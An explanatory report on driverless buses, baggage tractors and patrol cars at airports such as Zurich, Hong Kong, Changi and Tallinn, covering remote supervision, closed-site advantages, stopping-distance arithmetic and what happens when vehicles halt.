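# Driverless vehicles on closed sites such as airports, and why remote operators still supervise them

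## Where driverless vehicles run on closed sites today

Driverless buses, tractors and patrol cars operate on closed sites, where the owner decides who may enter, which vehicles may drive and what rules they follow. Airports are the main example. Several now run driverless vehicles on their own road networks, alongside baggage trains, fuel trucks and people on foot. Control room staff still watch the driverless vehicles and help when one cannot continue.

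Zurich Airport has one of the smaller examples. Its eight-place buses drive themselves between Gate 101, where staff enter, and the maintenance depot at Gate 130, and they stop several times on the way. The route crosses no taxiways, the roads aircraft use between the runway and their parking stands. Zurich Airport's *Autonomous shuttle for personnel* gives a top speed of 30 km/h, at least for the months when a safety driver was still on board. Two buses began running without one at the beginning of September 2026, initially without passengers, according to Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026). An employee of the ground handler Swissport or the transport company Krummen Kerzers now monitors the trips from what the airport calls a remote cockpit and can step in if a bus needs support.

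The route lies airside, in the restricted part of the airport where aircraft stand and move. Landside is the part open to the public. The airport invited staff to try the shuttle, but only those with a permit for the apron, the paved area where aircraft park. The fixed route and speed limit are part of the buses' operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of routes, speeds, weather and traffic conditions for which the developer designed the automated driving. The developer does not claim that the vehicle can drive itself outside the ODD.

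Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International. At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself within its ODD, but a person must take over when it signals for help. At Level 4, it drives itself within its ODD and can also reach a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. Airports use these labels more loosely. In Bus-News' *autonomous shuttle buses reach level 3 automation at zurich airport*, Raphaël Glaesener, the airport's senior innovation manager, describes Level 4 as a bus with no safety driver and only remote monitoring. Airport World's *Efficiency driver* (2026), on Hong Kong's fleet, describes it as safe operation with no manual intervention at all. The SAE definition is less demanding, because it specifies who must bring the vehicle to a safe stop but not whether anyone monitors it or who gets it moving again afterwards.

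A safety driver sits inside the vehicle, watches it and can take control or stop it. A remote operator works from outside over a data link, and the title covers three different jobs. In remote monitoring, the operator watches vehicles and receives their alerts without directing them. In remote assistance, the operator gives information, advice or permission to a vehicle that has stopped or cannot determine how to proceed, while its own system continues to drive. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. Airports seldom specify in their announcements which of these jobs their staff do. Zurich Airport says its cockpit staff monitor operations and can intervene to provide support, which could describe any of the three.

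### How the safety driver left the bus

Zurich Airport introduced its self-driving buses in stages, in an order typical of such projects. Before the buses started, the airport planned to send a self-driving car round the site for several days to map the route, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich airport to test self-driving shuttle bus for employees*. The buses began running in March 2025, at first without passengers. Staff have ridden in them since June 2025, with a safety driver in each bus and at what the airport called Level 3 automation, according to Bousfield's *Staff at Zurich Airport now using autonomous shuttle buses*.

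At the beginning of May 2026, the safety driver moved from behind the wheel to the back seat, where they could no longer steer but could watch and stop the bus if necessary. Staff in the remote cockpit were already following the trips, so they had about four months to practise while a colleague on board could still catch mistakes. In September, the buses began running without a safety driver on board. The former safety drivers trained for the cockpit and now monitor the buses from there, so they should at least know the route from their time on board.

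This took longer than the airport had hoped. In 2025, Glaesener thought the first tests without a safety driver might come by the end of that year "at the earliest", according to immo-invest.ch's *Autonomous shuttle buses reach new test phase at the airport*. They came about eight months after that.

Zurich Airport says the two buses drove more than 15,000 km in total over a year and a half, a modest distance of around 800 km a month for the pair. The airport published the figure within days of the first driverless trips, so the buses must have covered nearly all of that distance with a safety driver on board. The figure was therefore mostly evidence of how the buses drive when someone is there to correct them.

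It is unclear whether staff now ride at Level 4. The airport began each new stage by running the vehicles empty. In September, Glaesener expected employees to be back on board after about four weeks, around the start of October 2026, but no public confirmation seems to have followed. The pilot runs until the end of 2026, and the airport and its partners are still reviewing whether to continue with the two vehicles.

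### Hong Kong, Changi and Tallinn

Hong Kong International Airport has more than 70 driverless vehicles, according to Airport World: more than 56 electric baggage tractors, eight patrol cars and six staff buses. Together they have covered over 3 million km.

The tractors came first, in 2019. Each tows several dollies, the unpowered trailers that hold the bags, from the baggage hall to the aircraft. The tractors use three routes of 2.7 to 3.5 km, which they share with vehicles driven by airport staff. Each tractor navigates with satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, while cameras monitor the dollies behind it. In tunnels and on certain road sections, it can switch between the fast and slow lanes when one closes. At the aircraft's stand, the tractor releases its dollies automatically and drives back to a handover area to wait for the next job.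 A robotic arm now plugs in the charger.

The patrol cars follow the edge of the airfield in all weathers, checking for intruders within three metres of the security fence and for irregularities in the razor wire. They alert the airport's control centre when they detect either, so the remote staff receive reports about the fence as well as the car.

The six buses have carried staff since 2023 on three routes of 2.8 to 5.5 km that serve more than 20 working positions on the apron. An apron is airside by definition, although Airport World at one point calls this area "landside". Chen (2026), in *Hong Kong Airport To Launch Landside Autonomous Bus Service This Year*, also places the staff buses airside and describes their operation as a trial.

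The 3 million km total combines tractors, patrol cars and buses. Only six of the more than 70 vehicles are buses, so most of the distance probably comes from vehicles with nobody inside. The total also comes without a count of how often the control room had to help, which would be the most useful figure for judging it.

Two baggage tractors were working without a driver at Singapore's Changi Airport by early 2026. They carry passengers' bags between the baggage handling areas of Terminals 1 and 4. Airport World's *Autonomous times* (2026) reports that driverless operation followed nearly a year of trials and more than 5,000 test trips, and that the tractors work day and night and in heavy rain. A remote operator in a control centre watches them and can step in immediately. The airport planned to add six tractors later in 2026, on a different route between Terminal 2's baggage area and the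 aircraft stands, and to have 24 by 2027.

UISEE Technologies, a company from mainland China, supplied both Changi's tractors and Hong Kong's vehicles, and says it has supplied operator-free vehicles to 21 major airports. The two airports are therefore not fully independent evidence, because a strength or weakness of UISEE's system could show up at both. Other suppliers are at an earlier stage. For example, the British firm Aurrigo has demonstrated its baggage tractor, the Auto-DollyTug, to American and British aviation regulators in live operations at Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky International Airport.

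The newest of these deployments is at Tallinn Airport in Estonia. Eight-seat electric shuttles from the developer Auve Tech carry employees, tools and equipment between the hangars of Magnetic MRO, an aircraft maintenance company. Testing began in 2023 and commercial service in 2025. In August 2026 the regulator authorised the shuttles to run without a safety driver, and on 7 October the company demonstrated them without one, AviationPros reports. Each shuttle has its own remote supervisor.

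Auve Tech says that the shuttles cover about 1,000 km a week, more than Zurich's pair averaged in a month, and that their "autonomy rate" averages 99.9%. It is unclear what that percentage measures. If it is a share of distance, a human handles about one kilometre a week, and it matters whether that is one slow recovery around a parked truck or forty short interventions.

### Who rides

Most of these shuttles, including those in Zurich and Tallinn and Hong Kong's six buses, carry airport workers, while the tractors carry only bags. When companies refer to "passenger transport" at an airport, they usually mean taking mechanics or baggage handlers to their shifts. Air passengers currently cannot board the Zurich shuttles, though Blick's *Jetzt fahren am Flughafen Zürich Shuttlebusse ohne Personal* leaves open the possibility that similar vehicles may carry them one day.

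Hong Kong is planning the Airportcity Link, a landside bus service on public roads between the airport's commercial district and the Hong Kong Port of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macao. Each bus will hold 16 passengers. Airport World gives an initial capacity of up to 500 people an hour in each direction, rising to up to 2,000 in a later phase.

The service has not opened, and its expected start date has been pushed back. Early in 2026, both Airport World and Chen expected it to open that year. On 16 September, 林, in *施政報告｜機場兩自動駕駛項目有進展 無人巴士料明年首季可載客*, cited an unnamed source who expected commercial trips with no driver on board to begin between the end of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. As of 28 September, the city's Transport Department had not begun accepting applications for commercial operation but promised to do so by the end of the year, according to *自動車商業化運作年內接受申請* (2026) from Hong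 Kong's Information Services Department. The Standard's *Looking beyond the runway* now gives 2027 as the expected start.

One exception already in service is a shuttle at Phoenix Sky Harbor in Arizona. Made by the New Zealand manufacturer Ohmio, it takes air passengers from the East Economy car park to the airport's Sky Train station. Testing began in July 2026 as part of a six-month trial. According to KJZZ's *Phoenix Sky Harbor debuts autonomous shuttle for parking lot* (2026), the shuttle runs on weekday mornings and afternoons, with a break at midday. KJZZ calls it driverless and self-driving but does not mention whether an attendant rides along, so it is unclear how far Phoenix has progressed compared with Zurich. If an attendant is aboard and can stop the shuttle, Phoenix is roughly where Zurich was in May.

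Newark Liberty is at an earlier stage. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs the airport, scheduled separate two-week tests of shuttles from three firms, including Ohmio, for spring 2026 in an area closed to the public. It wants to use such shuttles to link the terminals to a new airport train, and may issue a formal request for proposals in 2027, Airport World reports.

### Claims to be first

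Several of these projects claim to be the first of their kind, and in Europe the claims overlap. Auve Tech calls Tallinn the first authorised autonomous passenger transport at a European airport without a safety driver on board. Zurich Airport claims only to be one of the first airports in Europe to run such buses. WeRide, the Chinese company that supplies Zurich's buses, had earlier called the project Europe's first commercial airport bus shuttle, according to *WeRide launches Robobus shuttle at Zurich Airport*, S&P Global AutoTechInsight's summary of the company's press release.

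Auve Tech's claim is probably right as worded, because it concerns the authorisation, which Tallinn had in August, before Zurich's first driverless trip in September. The dates do not quite settle which site carried people first, because Zurich's first trips carried nobody and the date on which a shuttle in Tallinn first carried someone without a safety driver is not public. Airport World's description of Hong Kong as the world's first airport to use Level 4 technology on all its autonomous vehicles also depends on its wording, since an airport with a single such vehicle could have met that test.

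### The stated motive

Coralie Klaus Boecker, who heads Zurich Airport's innovation hub, says that gradual automation can help airports with an emerging shortage of skilled workers, so the airport wanted to prepare early. Changi gives a similar reason, manpower productivity. Hong Kong's reasons are more financial. Steven Yiu, the airport authority's executive director for airport operations, told Airport World that the main aim was to help business partners cut costs and become more efficient. The authority paid for the vehicles and rents them to the companies that handle aircraft and baggage. Yiu estimates that each tractor saves four driving positions on average, so that 56 of them replace more than 200 drivers.

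His estimate counts only drivers. The authority also says it can now put more technical staff in its control centres, and a net figure would have to subtract them. In Zurich, Blick notes, the buses have replaced no workers so far, because the safety drivers moved to the cockpit. Tallinn's shuttles have no worker on board, but each still needs its own supervisor. Easing a labour shortage depends on having one person watch several vehicles, which both projects expect to do later but neither does yet.

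## Why a controlled site is easier to drive than a public road

How many vehicles one person can watch depends partly on how often those vehicles need help. A site owner can reduce the need for help before the first trip, because the owner chooses the roads, sets the speed limit and decides who else may drive there. A town council has much less control over its streets and cannot, for example, require every motorist to take a test about a new shuttle bus.

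### What the owner can settle in advance

The simplest measure is to fix the route and map it. Engineers record the lanes in advance, so the vehicle doesn't have to work out where they run while also watching for traffic, as it would on an unfamiliar road. Ohmio, which made the Phoenix shuttle, compares its programmed route to an imaginary rail, according to Airside International's *Driving automation in apron shuttles* (2026). Its staff map the route to the centimetre and set the shuttle's position on the road, its acceleration and its stops. The sensors mainly have to detect what is not on the map, such as a parked truck or a person. A fixed route also has a limited number of junctions, so engineers can test the vehicle at every one.

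Zurich's route passes two hangars and the central warehouse, according to Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency. After the mapping, in February 2025, drivers drove the buses manually back and forth along the route so that the software could learn the vehicles, objects and situations it would meet, Zurich Airport says. A map alone would not have covered these, because airport roads carry many vehicles that are rare in a city.

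Zurich also avoided one of the hardest parts of airport driving by choosing a route that crosses no taxiway. Changi Airport Group's *Airside Driving Theory Handbook* (2024) shows how much drivers must do at a taxiway crossing in Singapore. They must stop at the line whatever the warning lights show, look for aircraft in both directions and check that the road beyond is clear. They may not cross in front of an approaching aircraft or within 250 m behind a taxiing one, and they must wait for any aircraft standing still on the taxiway. They also may not stop on any part of the crossing. This rule is difficult for a driverless vehicle, which usually responds to a problem by stopping.

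An owner can also control who drives and walks near the vehicle. Everyone who drives airside at Changi needs an airfield permit as well as an ordinary driving licence. New drivers take a theory test and then a practical test of about an hour. The permit lasts one or two years, and drivers attend a refresher course before renewing it. Each vehicle needs its own permit too. On the apron and in the baggage halls, people on foot wear high-visibility vests with at least half a square metre of fluorescent material, so a camera is more likely to detect them than pedestrians on a city pavement at night.

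These measures remove much of the unpredictability of other drivers, and they let the airport brief every driver before a new vehicle arrives. Zurich Airport tells staff to keep their distance from its buses, which may brake suddenly, and to park where a bus has room to pass. Trained drivers still break rules, though. Changi has put mobile cameras at taxiway crossings because some drivers failed to stop there.

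Hong Kong went further and changed the traffic rules. Airside drivers there must give way to autonomous vehicles, and only emergency and recovery vehicles are exempt, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2024). Failing to give way is an offence that carries traffic penalties, according to the department's *Autonomous Vehicle Applications at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2023).

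Hong Kong's rule that human drivers wait for autonomous vehicles removes the need to negotiate who goes first. At a junction without lights, human drivers often settle this by small cues, such as slowing early or creeping forward. Software can misread those cues, and a cautious system may wait for a long time. The autonomous vehicle still has to check that the other driver has stopped, and Hong Kong tested its vehicles at junctions and roundabouts before letting them into service.

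Singapore leaves more of this work to the software. Under Changi's handbook, drivers need only look out for autonomous vehicles and exercise caution around them. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) expects the vehicles to follow the ordinary airside give-way rules at junctions without signals, according to its *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025). A driver going straight ahead at such a junction gives way to a vehicle coming straight from the right, so the software has to judge how fast that vehicle is approaching and whether it will turn. Hong Kong's rule avoids most of that judgement, but it makes everyone else wait, and the total waiting time rises as the driverless fleet grows.

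The remaining measures are physical. CAAS wants airports to clearly mark the areas reserved for autonomous vehicles, including parking spaces and the zones where a person hands a vehicle over or takes it back, so that it is clear where automated driving ends. At blind spots, diversions and busy junctions, it suggests traffic lights, roadside sensors or marshallers to help with traffic that the vehicle's own sensors cannot detect in time. It also suggests that traffic lights send their state to vehicles by radio, so that a vehicle does not depend on a camera to read the lights in low sun. Hong Kong's airport had not installed such a link by late 2024 but planned to explore it.

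Radio coverage matters less for the driving itself, but the control room depends on it. CAAS recommends wireless stations along the whole route, on channels that do not interfere with air navigation. The engineer Edmund Leung writes in *HKIA shows way with autonomous vehicles* that Hong Kong's airport runs its own 5G network and regulates every device that connects to it. A bus company on public roads usually has to share a commercial network with everyone else's phones.

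### How much low speed helps

Low speed is probably the most useful measure of all, and simple arithmetic shows why. A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the reaction time before it begins to brake, and a the rate at which it slows down. The first term is the distance it covers while reacting, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Take a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 2 m/s². At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the vehicle travels 5.6 m before it starts to brake and another 30.9 m before it stops, so it needs about 36 m in all.

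The reaction time and braking rate are illustrative and do not describe any particular vehicle. The speeds are real limits or maximum speeds wherever the second column names a place or a vehicle. The last column shows the energy of an impact, which grows with the square of the speed, relative to an impact by the same vehicle at 15 km/h.

| Speed | Where it applies | Stopping distance | Impact energy |
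|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | Limit on Changi's aircraft stands | 1.2 m | 0.1 |
| 15 km/h | Example only | 6 m | 1 |
| 30 km/h | Maximum for Zurich's buses | 22 m | 4 |
| 35 km/h | Limit on Hong Kong's airside roads | 28 m | 5.4 |
| 40 km/h | Example only | 36 m | 7.1 |
| 50 km/h | Limit on one of Changi's roads; maximum for Ohmio's newer shuttles | 55 m | 11 |
| 80 km/h | Maximum for WeRide's robotaxis on Swiss public roads | 135 m | 28 |

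A vehicle at 50 km/h is moving slightly more than three times as fast as one at 15 km/h, but it needs more than eight times the distance to stop. A faster computer would not help much at 50 km/h, because braking takes up most of the 55 m stopping distance. Halving the reaction time would save only about 3.5 m. Braking twice as hard would save about 24 m, but it could throw passengers forward or shift a load of bags.

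The same formula gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within the distance its sensors cover. If the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle 20 m ahead, that speed is about 29 km/h. If a blind corner or a cloudburst cuts the distance to 10 m, the speed falls to about 19 km/h. A vehicle limited to 30 km/h therefore has to slow down less often, and by less, than one that normally drives at 50 km/h.

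A low speed limit for all vehicles also makes junctions easier to cross. Suppose a bus needs five seconds to clear a crossing. Traffic covers 49 m in that time at 35 km/h and 111 m at 80 km/h, so at the lower speed the bus's sensors need less than half the range. Some airport roads have higher limits, though. On one road towards Terminal 3 at Changi, the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h, so a vehicle using both parts would have to be safe at 50 km/h or drive more slowly than the traffic around it.

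### What remains hard

Aircraft have right of way over vehicles, driverless or not, and Hong Kong's give-way rule cannot change that. How often a vehicle meets an aircraft depends on which road it uses. Changi has primary roads in front of its aircraft stands, on the side the parked aircraft face, and secondary roads behind them. Aircraft cross the secondary roads when they back out of their stands, so Changi reserves those roads for vehicles too tall for the primary roads and others it has specifically authorised.

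Drivers on the secondary road have to work out that an aircraft is about to move from small signs, such as a lit anti-collision light, an attached tug, a passenger bridge that has pulled away, or a missing safety cone behind the tail. If they see any of these, they must not enter the road, and drivers already on it must stop and move to the edge of the nearest stand. A driverless vehicle that detected only moving obstacles would react too late, and one that simply stopped in its lane could end up in the aircraft's path.

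Aircraft are also an odd shape for sensors set up to detect cars. The US National Academies report *Advanced Ground Vehicle Technologies for Airside Operations* noted that "vertical spatial features" still raised questions about recognising aircraft. Much of an airliner is well above the ground, so a sensor aimed at bumper height could detect the wheels and miss the wing.

Jet blast is even harder to handle, because cameras and lidar cannot detect it directly. Changi's drivers must keep 76 m clear behind a stationary aircraft with its engines running, although the road there may look empty. They must also stay 7.5 m from the front of an engine and 5 m from a wingtip. A driverless vehicle needs either some sign that the engines are running or a route that always stays clear of the blast, which is another reason Zurich's choice of route looks sensible.

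A site's owner cannot control rain, which affects both the sensors and the brakes. CAAS wants a vehicle to show it can operate safely through two hours of rain at 3 mm or more every five minutes, and half an hour at 5 mm or more. A vehicle that has passed everything else may start work without a safety driver in dry weather, but it needs one on board in wet weather until it has completed the rain test. Aurrigo says that it has developed a "rain algorithm" after very heavy rain at some of its Asian sites, and that it is testing a shuttle on snowy roads in Ottawa. It has not published how the shuttles performed.

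Ground equipment left in the way is a more ordinary problem. Changi has separate areas for staging and parking equipment, and requires staff to park in an orderly way. People in a hurry still leave things sticking out, which is presumably why Zurich asks its staff to leave room for the bus. A human driver can judge the gap and edge over the centre line, but a shuttle that follows a path set to the centimetre has less freedom, and a thin bar or an overhanging edge can be difficult to detect. In testing, CAAS requires a control room to handle situations that include a vehicle stuck behind an obstacle.

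Temporary works make a map less useful. When a contractor closes a lane, the stored route leads into the closure until someone updates it or the software finds a way round. Drivers at Changi must follow work zone signs and obey instructions from authorised officers, who may come from the airport company, the emergency services or the police. CAAS expects autonomous vehicles to respond safely to road works and to people directing traffic.

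That last requirement is demanding because the software has to recognise that someone is signalling, that the person has the authority to do so, and that the signal is meant for this vehicle. Many gestures on an apron are meant for somebody else. For instance, once an aircraft has parked, a ground crew member wearing a headset gives a thumbs-up to show that vehicles may approach. A passing shuttle should ignore that signal, but a baggage tractor waiting at the same stand should act on it.

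### Quiet roads and busy stands

People who call airports easy places for driverless vehicles usually point to their quieter roads. Gopal (2025), in *WeRide introduces Robobus shuttle service at Zurich Airport*, calls Zurich's route an ideal place for a first deployment because it is separate from flight operations. Leung says Hong Kong's airside roads are less busy than the city's and therefore more manageable for testing. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department seems to say the opposite in its 2023 paper, calling the airside complex and dynamic, with "minimal tolerance for error", because aircraft, vehicles and ground crew all move there at once.

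Both views are reasonable because they concern different parts of the airport. A service road has lanes, junctions, a speed limit and trained drivers. It resembles a public road without most of the difficult traffic, although it still has pedestrians, parked vehicles and the occasional contractor. An aircraft stand has few of these features. Vehicles approach the aircraft from several directions, hoses and cables lie on the ground, and the layout changes as equipment arrives and leaves.

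The order of events matters on a stand as well. After an aircraft arrives at Changi, drivers wait outside a red line until it has stopped, its engines are off and spooling down, and its anti-collision lights are out. They also wait for the wheel chocks and cones to be placed and for a thumbs-up. A vehicle on a service road can usually proceed once its path is clear, but the path onto a stand may be clear for several minutes before it is safe to enter.

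The National Academies drew the same distinction when nobody had documented automated airside driving in the United States. They thought airports could automate vehicles with more confidence in areas without aircraft, such as along the perimeter fence. They judged that automated pushback, in which a tug moves an aircraft off its stand with no one steering, was not yet feasible because the activity around it was too complex for the sensors and software of the time. They wanted a driver on board any automated vehicle that worked near aircraft. They also noted that a baggage tractor's chain of trailers can jackknife, unlike a single shuttle.

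Hong Kong has since gone beyond part of that advice, but it started with the easier places. Its driverless baggage tractors began work on a dedicated road in 2019, after more than a year and a half of trials and development. Patrol cars started on the perimeter in 2021, and by 2022 tractors were hauling cargo through a vehicle tunnel. Tractors did not start driving into aircraft stands until 2023. So driverless vehicles can work on stands, at least for towing baggage, though nobody has published how often the tractors need help there compared with the open road. Their success also does not show that software can do pushback, which is a different job.

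Low speed makes up for some of the difficulty on a stand. At Changi's limit of 5 km/h, the vehicle in the example above stops in 1.2 m. But even a slow collision that would only scratch a van can ground an aircraft until engineers inspect it. Closed sites are therefore easiest where they are most like Zurich's route, and the advantage shrinks as vehicles get closer to aircraft. The tractors planned for Changi's aircraft stands will have a harder task than the present ones.

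### Why success on one route does not carry over

Some of a vehicle's abilities carry over to a new location. Software that recognises a pedestrian in Hong Kong will probably recognise one in Singapore, and the brakes and steering work the same way in both. But the vehicle needs a new map, and it has to deal with different driving rules, a different radio network and the different habits of other road users.

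CAAS lets a developer adapt a vehicle to a new airport's traffic rules, signs, road surface and weather and still counts it as the same system, which suggests that developers normally have to make these changes. Vehicles with at least a year of safe service at other airports can take a shorter test programme in Singapore, but they still begin in a controlled area. Vehicles proven only on public roads need a further safety assessment first, because city driving gives them little experience around aircraft.

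Even at one airport, a vehicle's record covers only the conditions in which it has driven. CAAS wants further tests when a service adds a new route or extends from daytime into the evening. A change to the road layout or the driving rules can also invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Hong Kong set separate acceptance criteria for its tractors, patrol cars and buses, although they all came from one supplier and used the same airport.

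Zurich Airport says WeRide and Renault had already tested its bus in Paris traffic. Paris is by most measures a harder place to drive than the road to a maintenance depot, but the airport still mapped the route and ran its own trials. Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, likewise spent the first phase of its trial with two Ohmio buses adapting the technology to its own infrastructure.

Measures that make a site easier to drive can also make its results less applicable elsewhere. Hong Kong's vehicles have covered most of their distance on roads where other drivers must give way to them. That distance is weaker evidence of how the vehicles would perform at Changi, where drivers need only be cautious under the handbook, even though the same company supplies both airports. It provides little evidence about public roads, which have no such rule.

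The change is even larger when a supplier takes its vehicles outside the airport. In the Furttal valley near Zurich, WeRide's robotaxis have approval for a 221 km network with around 460 stops, according to the Swiss Federal Roads Office, and may drive at up to 80 km/h. That trial has its own permit and test phases. In Hong Kong, the Transport Department did not approve trials on Airport Island without backup staff on board until July 2026, according to The Standard's *Airport Island cleared for fully driverless vehicle trials* (2026). By then, driverless tractors had been working inside the airport fence for about seven years.

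## What happens when the vehicle stops and cannot continue

Even on a mapped road among trained drivers, a driverless bus will eventually come up behind a truck left in its lane. Zurich Airport's buses stop by themselves at an unexpected obstacle, and staff in the remote cockpit then assess the situation and help the bus past if necessary, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich airport trials autonomous buses for employees*.

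When the sensors detect an object on the stored route, the software works out possible paths around it and discards any that would hit something, leave the mapped road or break a traffic rule. If no path is left, the vehicle brakes to a halt. Many halts end on their own because a truck driver returns or a pedestrian walks on, so the developer has to choose how long the vehicle waits before it raises an alert. A short wait sends the control room many alerts about pedestrians, but a long one leaves the road blocked.

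CAAS wants the alert to be audible as well as visible, which helps if the operator is looking at another screen. It also wants the vehicle to show people nearby whether it is in autonomous, manual or failure mode. A baggage driver waiting behind a stopped bus can then tell whether the bus is giving way or has broken down. The bus stays where it is until the way clears or a person responds.

Getting the vehicle moving again takes several more steps. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes the driving-related actions a remote operator can take after automated driving stops. It presents them in a state diagram, which shows the states a vehicle can be in and the actions that lead from one to the next. Users can modify the diagram where a country's law forbids one of these actions.

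The standards call the halted state a minimal risk condition. SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" is a weaker word than "safe". Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the risk remaining after the stop may still be unacceptably high.

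### What makes a vehicle stop

The most ordinary cause is a blocked lane, which can stop a vehicle that is working properly. Suppose a bus must drive 30 m in the oncoming lane at 10 km/h to pass a parked truck. This takes about 11 seconds, in which time an oncoming vehicle at 35 km/h covers about 105 m. The bus would therefore need about 135 m of empty road before pulling out, and the truck hides part of the view. A developer may therefore not let the bus do this on its own and leave the decision to a person.

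A sensor fault is more serious because it limits where the vehicle can stop. A bus with working sensors can pull over to the roadside, but one without them may have to stop in its lane because it can no longer check the space it would pull into. CAAS wants each vehicle to check automatically that its navigation and obstacle detection equipment works, and staff to check the sensors every day before the vehicle sets off.

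A lost data link cuts the vehicle off from the control room, so CAAS expects it to stop safely when it detects a network fault and to stay there until a safety driver or remote operator has securely taken over. The vehicle's alert normally travels over the same link, so the control room has to treat a loss of contact as an alert. If the link does not come back, someone has to go out to the vehicle.

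The worst time to lose the link is while an operator is guiding the vehicle. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls an operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the vehicle is left without an operator in a place its own system was not built to handle. It could hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it from behind.

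One proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to a minimal risk condition, using a separate system built for that purpose. This is stricter than requiring good reception, but the developer no longer has to guarantee a reliable connection, something its proponents consider almost impossible to do.

Bad weather is easier to foresee. Operators can call vehicles in when the forecast is poor, but a sudden downpour may still stop one partway along its route, or a whole fleet at once.

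In tests for a Swiss Federal Roads Office study, two driverless vehicles made emergency stops for harmless objects such as branches and plastic bags. Remote operators resolved the stops by steering round the object or driving slowly over it. The vehicles worked as their developers intended, but in *When no one is behind the wheel*, an interview by Sauvain, project leaders Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri call these false alarms a critical practical problem.

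An unclear gesture can also halt a vehicle. If the software detects a raised arm but cannot tell whether it means "stop" or "come on", staying put is usually safer.

### Why the software stops when in doubt

Designers prefer to stop because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that an object ahead is a real hazard, C the cost of hitting it and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

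pC > (1 − p)S, or equivalently p > S/(C + S)

If, for illustration, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance that an object is a real hazard is above about 0.1%. Only about one in 1,000 objects at that threshold is a real hazard, so a well-designed vehicle will stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Needless stops also create much of the control room's work, because someone has to look at each bag and clear it. Scherwey and Murri expect demand for this support to grow with the number of vehicles. A developer could reduce the work by raising the threshold for stopping, but the vehicle would then hit more real hazards. If an operator can clear a bag in ten seconds, a needless stop wastes less time, so the developer can make the vehicle more cautious.

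The calculation depends on a needless stop being cheap. In front of an ambulance or on a taxiway, it may not be.

### When stopping does harm

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places or failed to respond to people, nearly all on American city streets. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away by hand. In severe weather, several robotaxis there pulled over, as their developers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and streetcars.

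The researchers sorted the incidents by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. Their table has 11 entries, including five from a single hearing in the California legislature and one about a delivery robot. They acknowledge that the sample is small, and without the distance driven it cannot show how often such stops happen. The incidents do show that a vehicle can stop correctly by its own rules and still cause harm.

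Airports have some advantages when a bus stops. Staff are close enough to move it, and Zurich Airport allows other drivers to overtake its buses. But an airliner cannot steer round a bus stopped on a taxiway crossing. CAAS wants operators trained to get a vehicle out of active lanes before it stops, and wants vehicles to pull over or adjust their speed for emergency vehicles. A bus stuck behind a truck may be unable to do either when a fire engine approaches from behind.

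A stopped vehicle can also strand its passengers. With no driver on board, someone has to tell them remotely whether to stay in their seats, and on the airside they cannot just get out and walk across the apron. Air passengers, such as those on the Phoenix shuttle, may miss a flight.

Sudden braking can cause a crash too. In an earlier study, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the first vehicle braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted. Under their assumptions, they judged straight-line braking unsafe as a fallback.

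Tandon and colleagues propose that vehicles take instructions from people on the spot. The software would estimate what a gesture means and whether the person making it has the authority to direct traffic. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or bad weather. Tandon and colleagues also want vehicles to follow spoken instructions after checking that the instructions are safe, though noise from a running jet engine could make this difficult.

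Another proposal is to send vehicles official data on road works and to improve remote assistance and remote driving. The data feed looks the most useful of these for airports. Its coverage of American roads is limited because local transport authorities have to take part, but an airport controls the works on its own site and could send every vehicle details of a closure before it begins.

### The fall in Columbus

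A sudden stop can also injure the people on board. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly while driving at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) on a public road in the Linden neighbourhood of Columbus, Ohio. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, announced the suspension of passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020).

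EasyMile concluded that a slight deviation in the steering had caused the stop. Smart Columbus, the city's transport programme, explains in *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024) that the deviation broke a rule in the shuttle's "safety chain", the set of conditions it must meet to keep driving, so the shuttle stopped as programmed. Uneven weight on board or a poor road surface can have the same effect, and the sensors can also pick up insects or another vehicle's exhaust. The programme had run 115 tests and exercises before the launch.

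Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that EasyMile called the stop "the safest response". Stopping for a steering fault is reasonable, but the shuttle may not have needed to brake so hard. A passenger without a seat belt starts to slide when the vehicle slows at more than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between passenger and seat and g is 9.8 m/s². This threshold does not depend on speed, so driving slowly does not prevent the slide.

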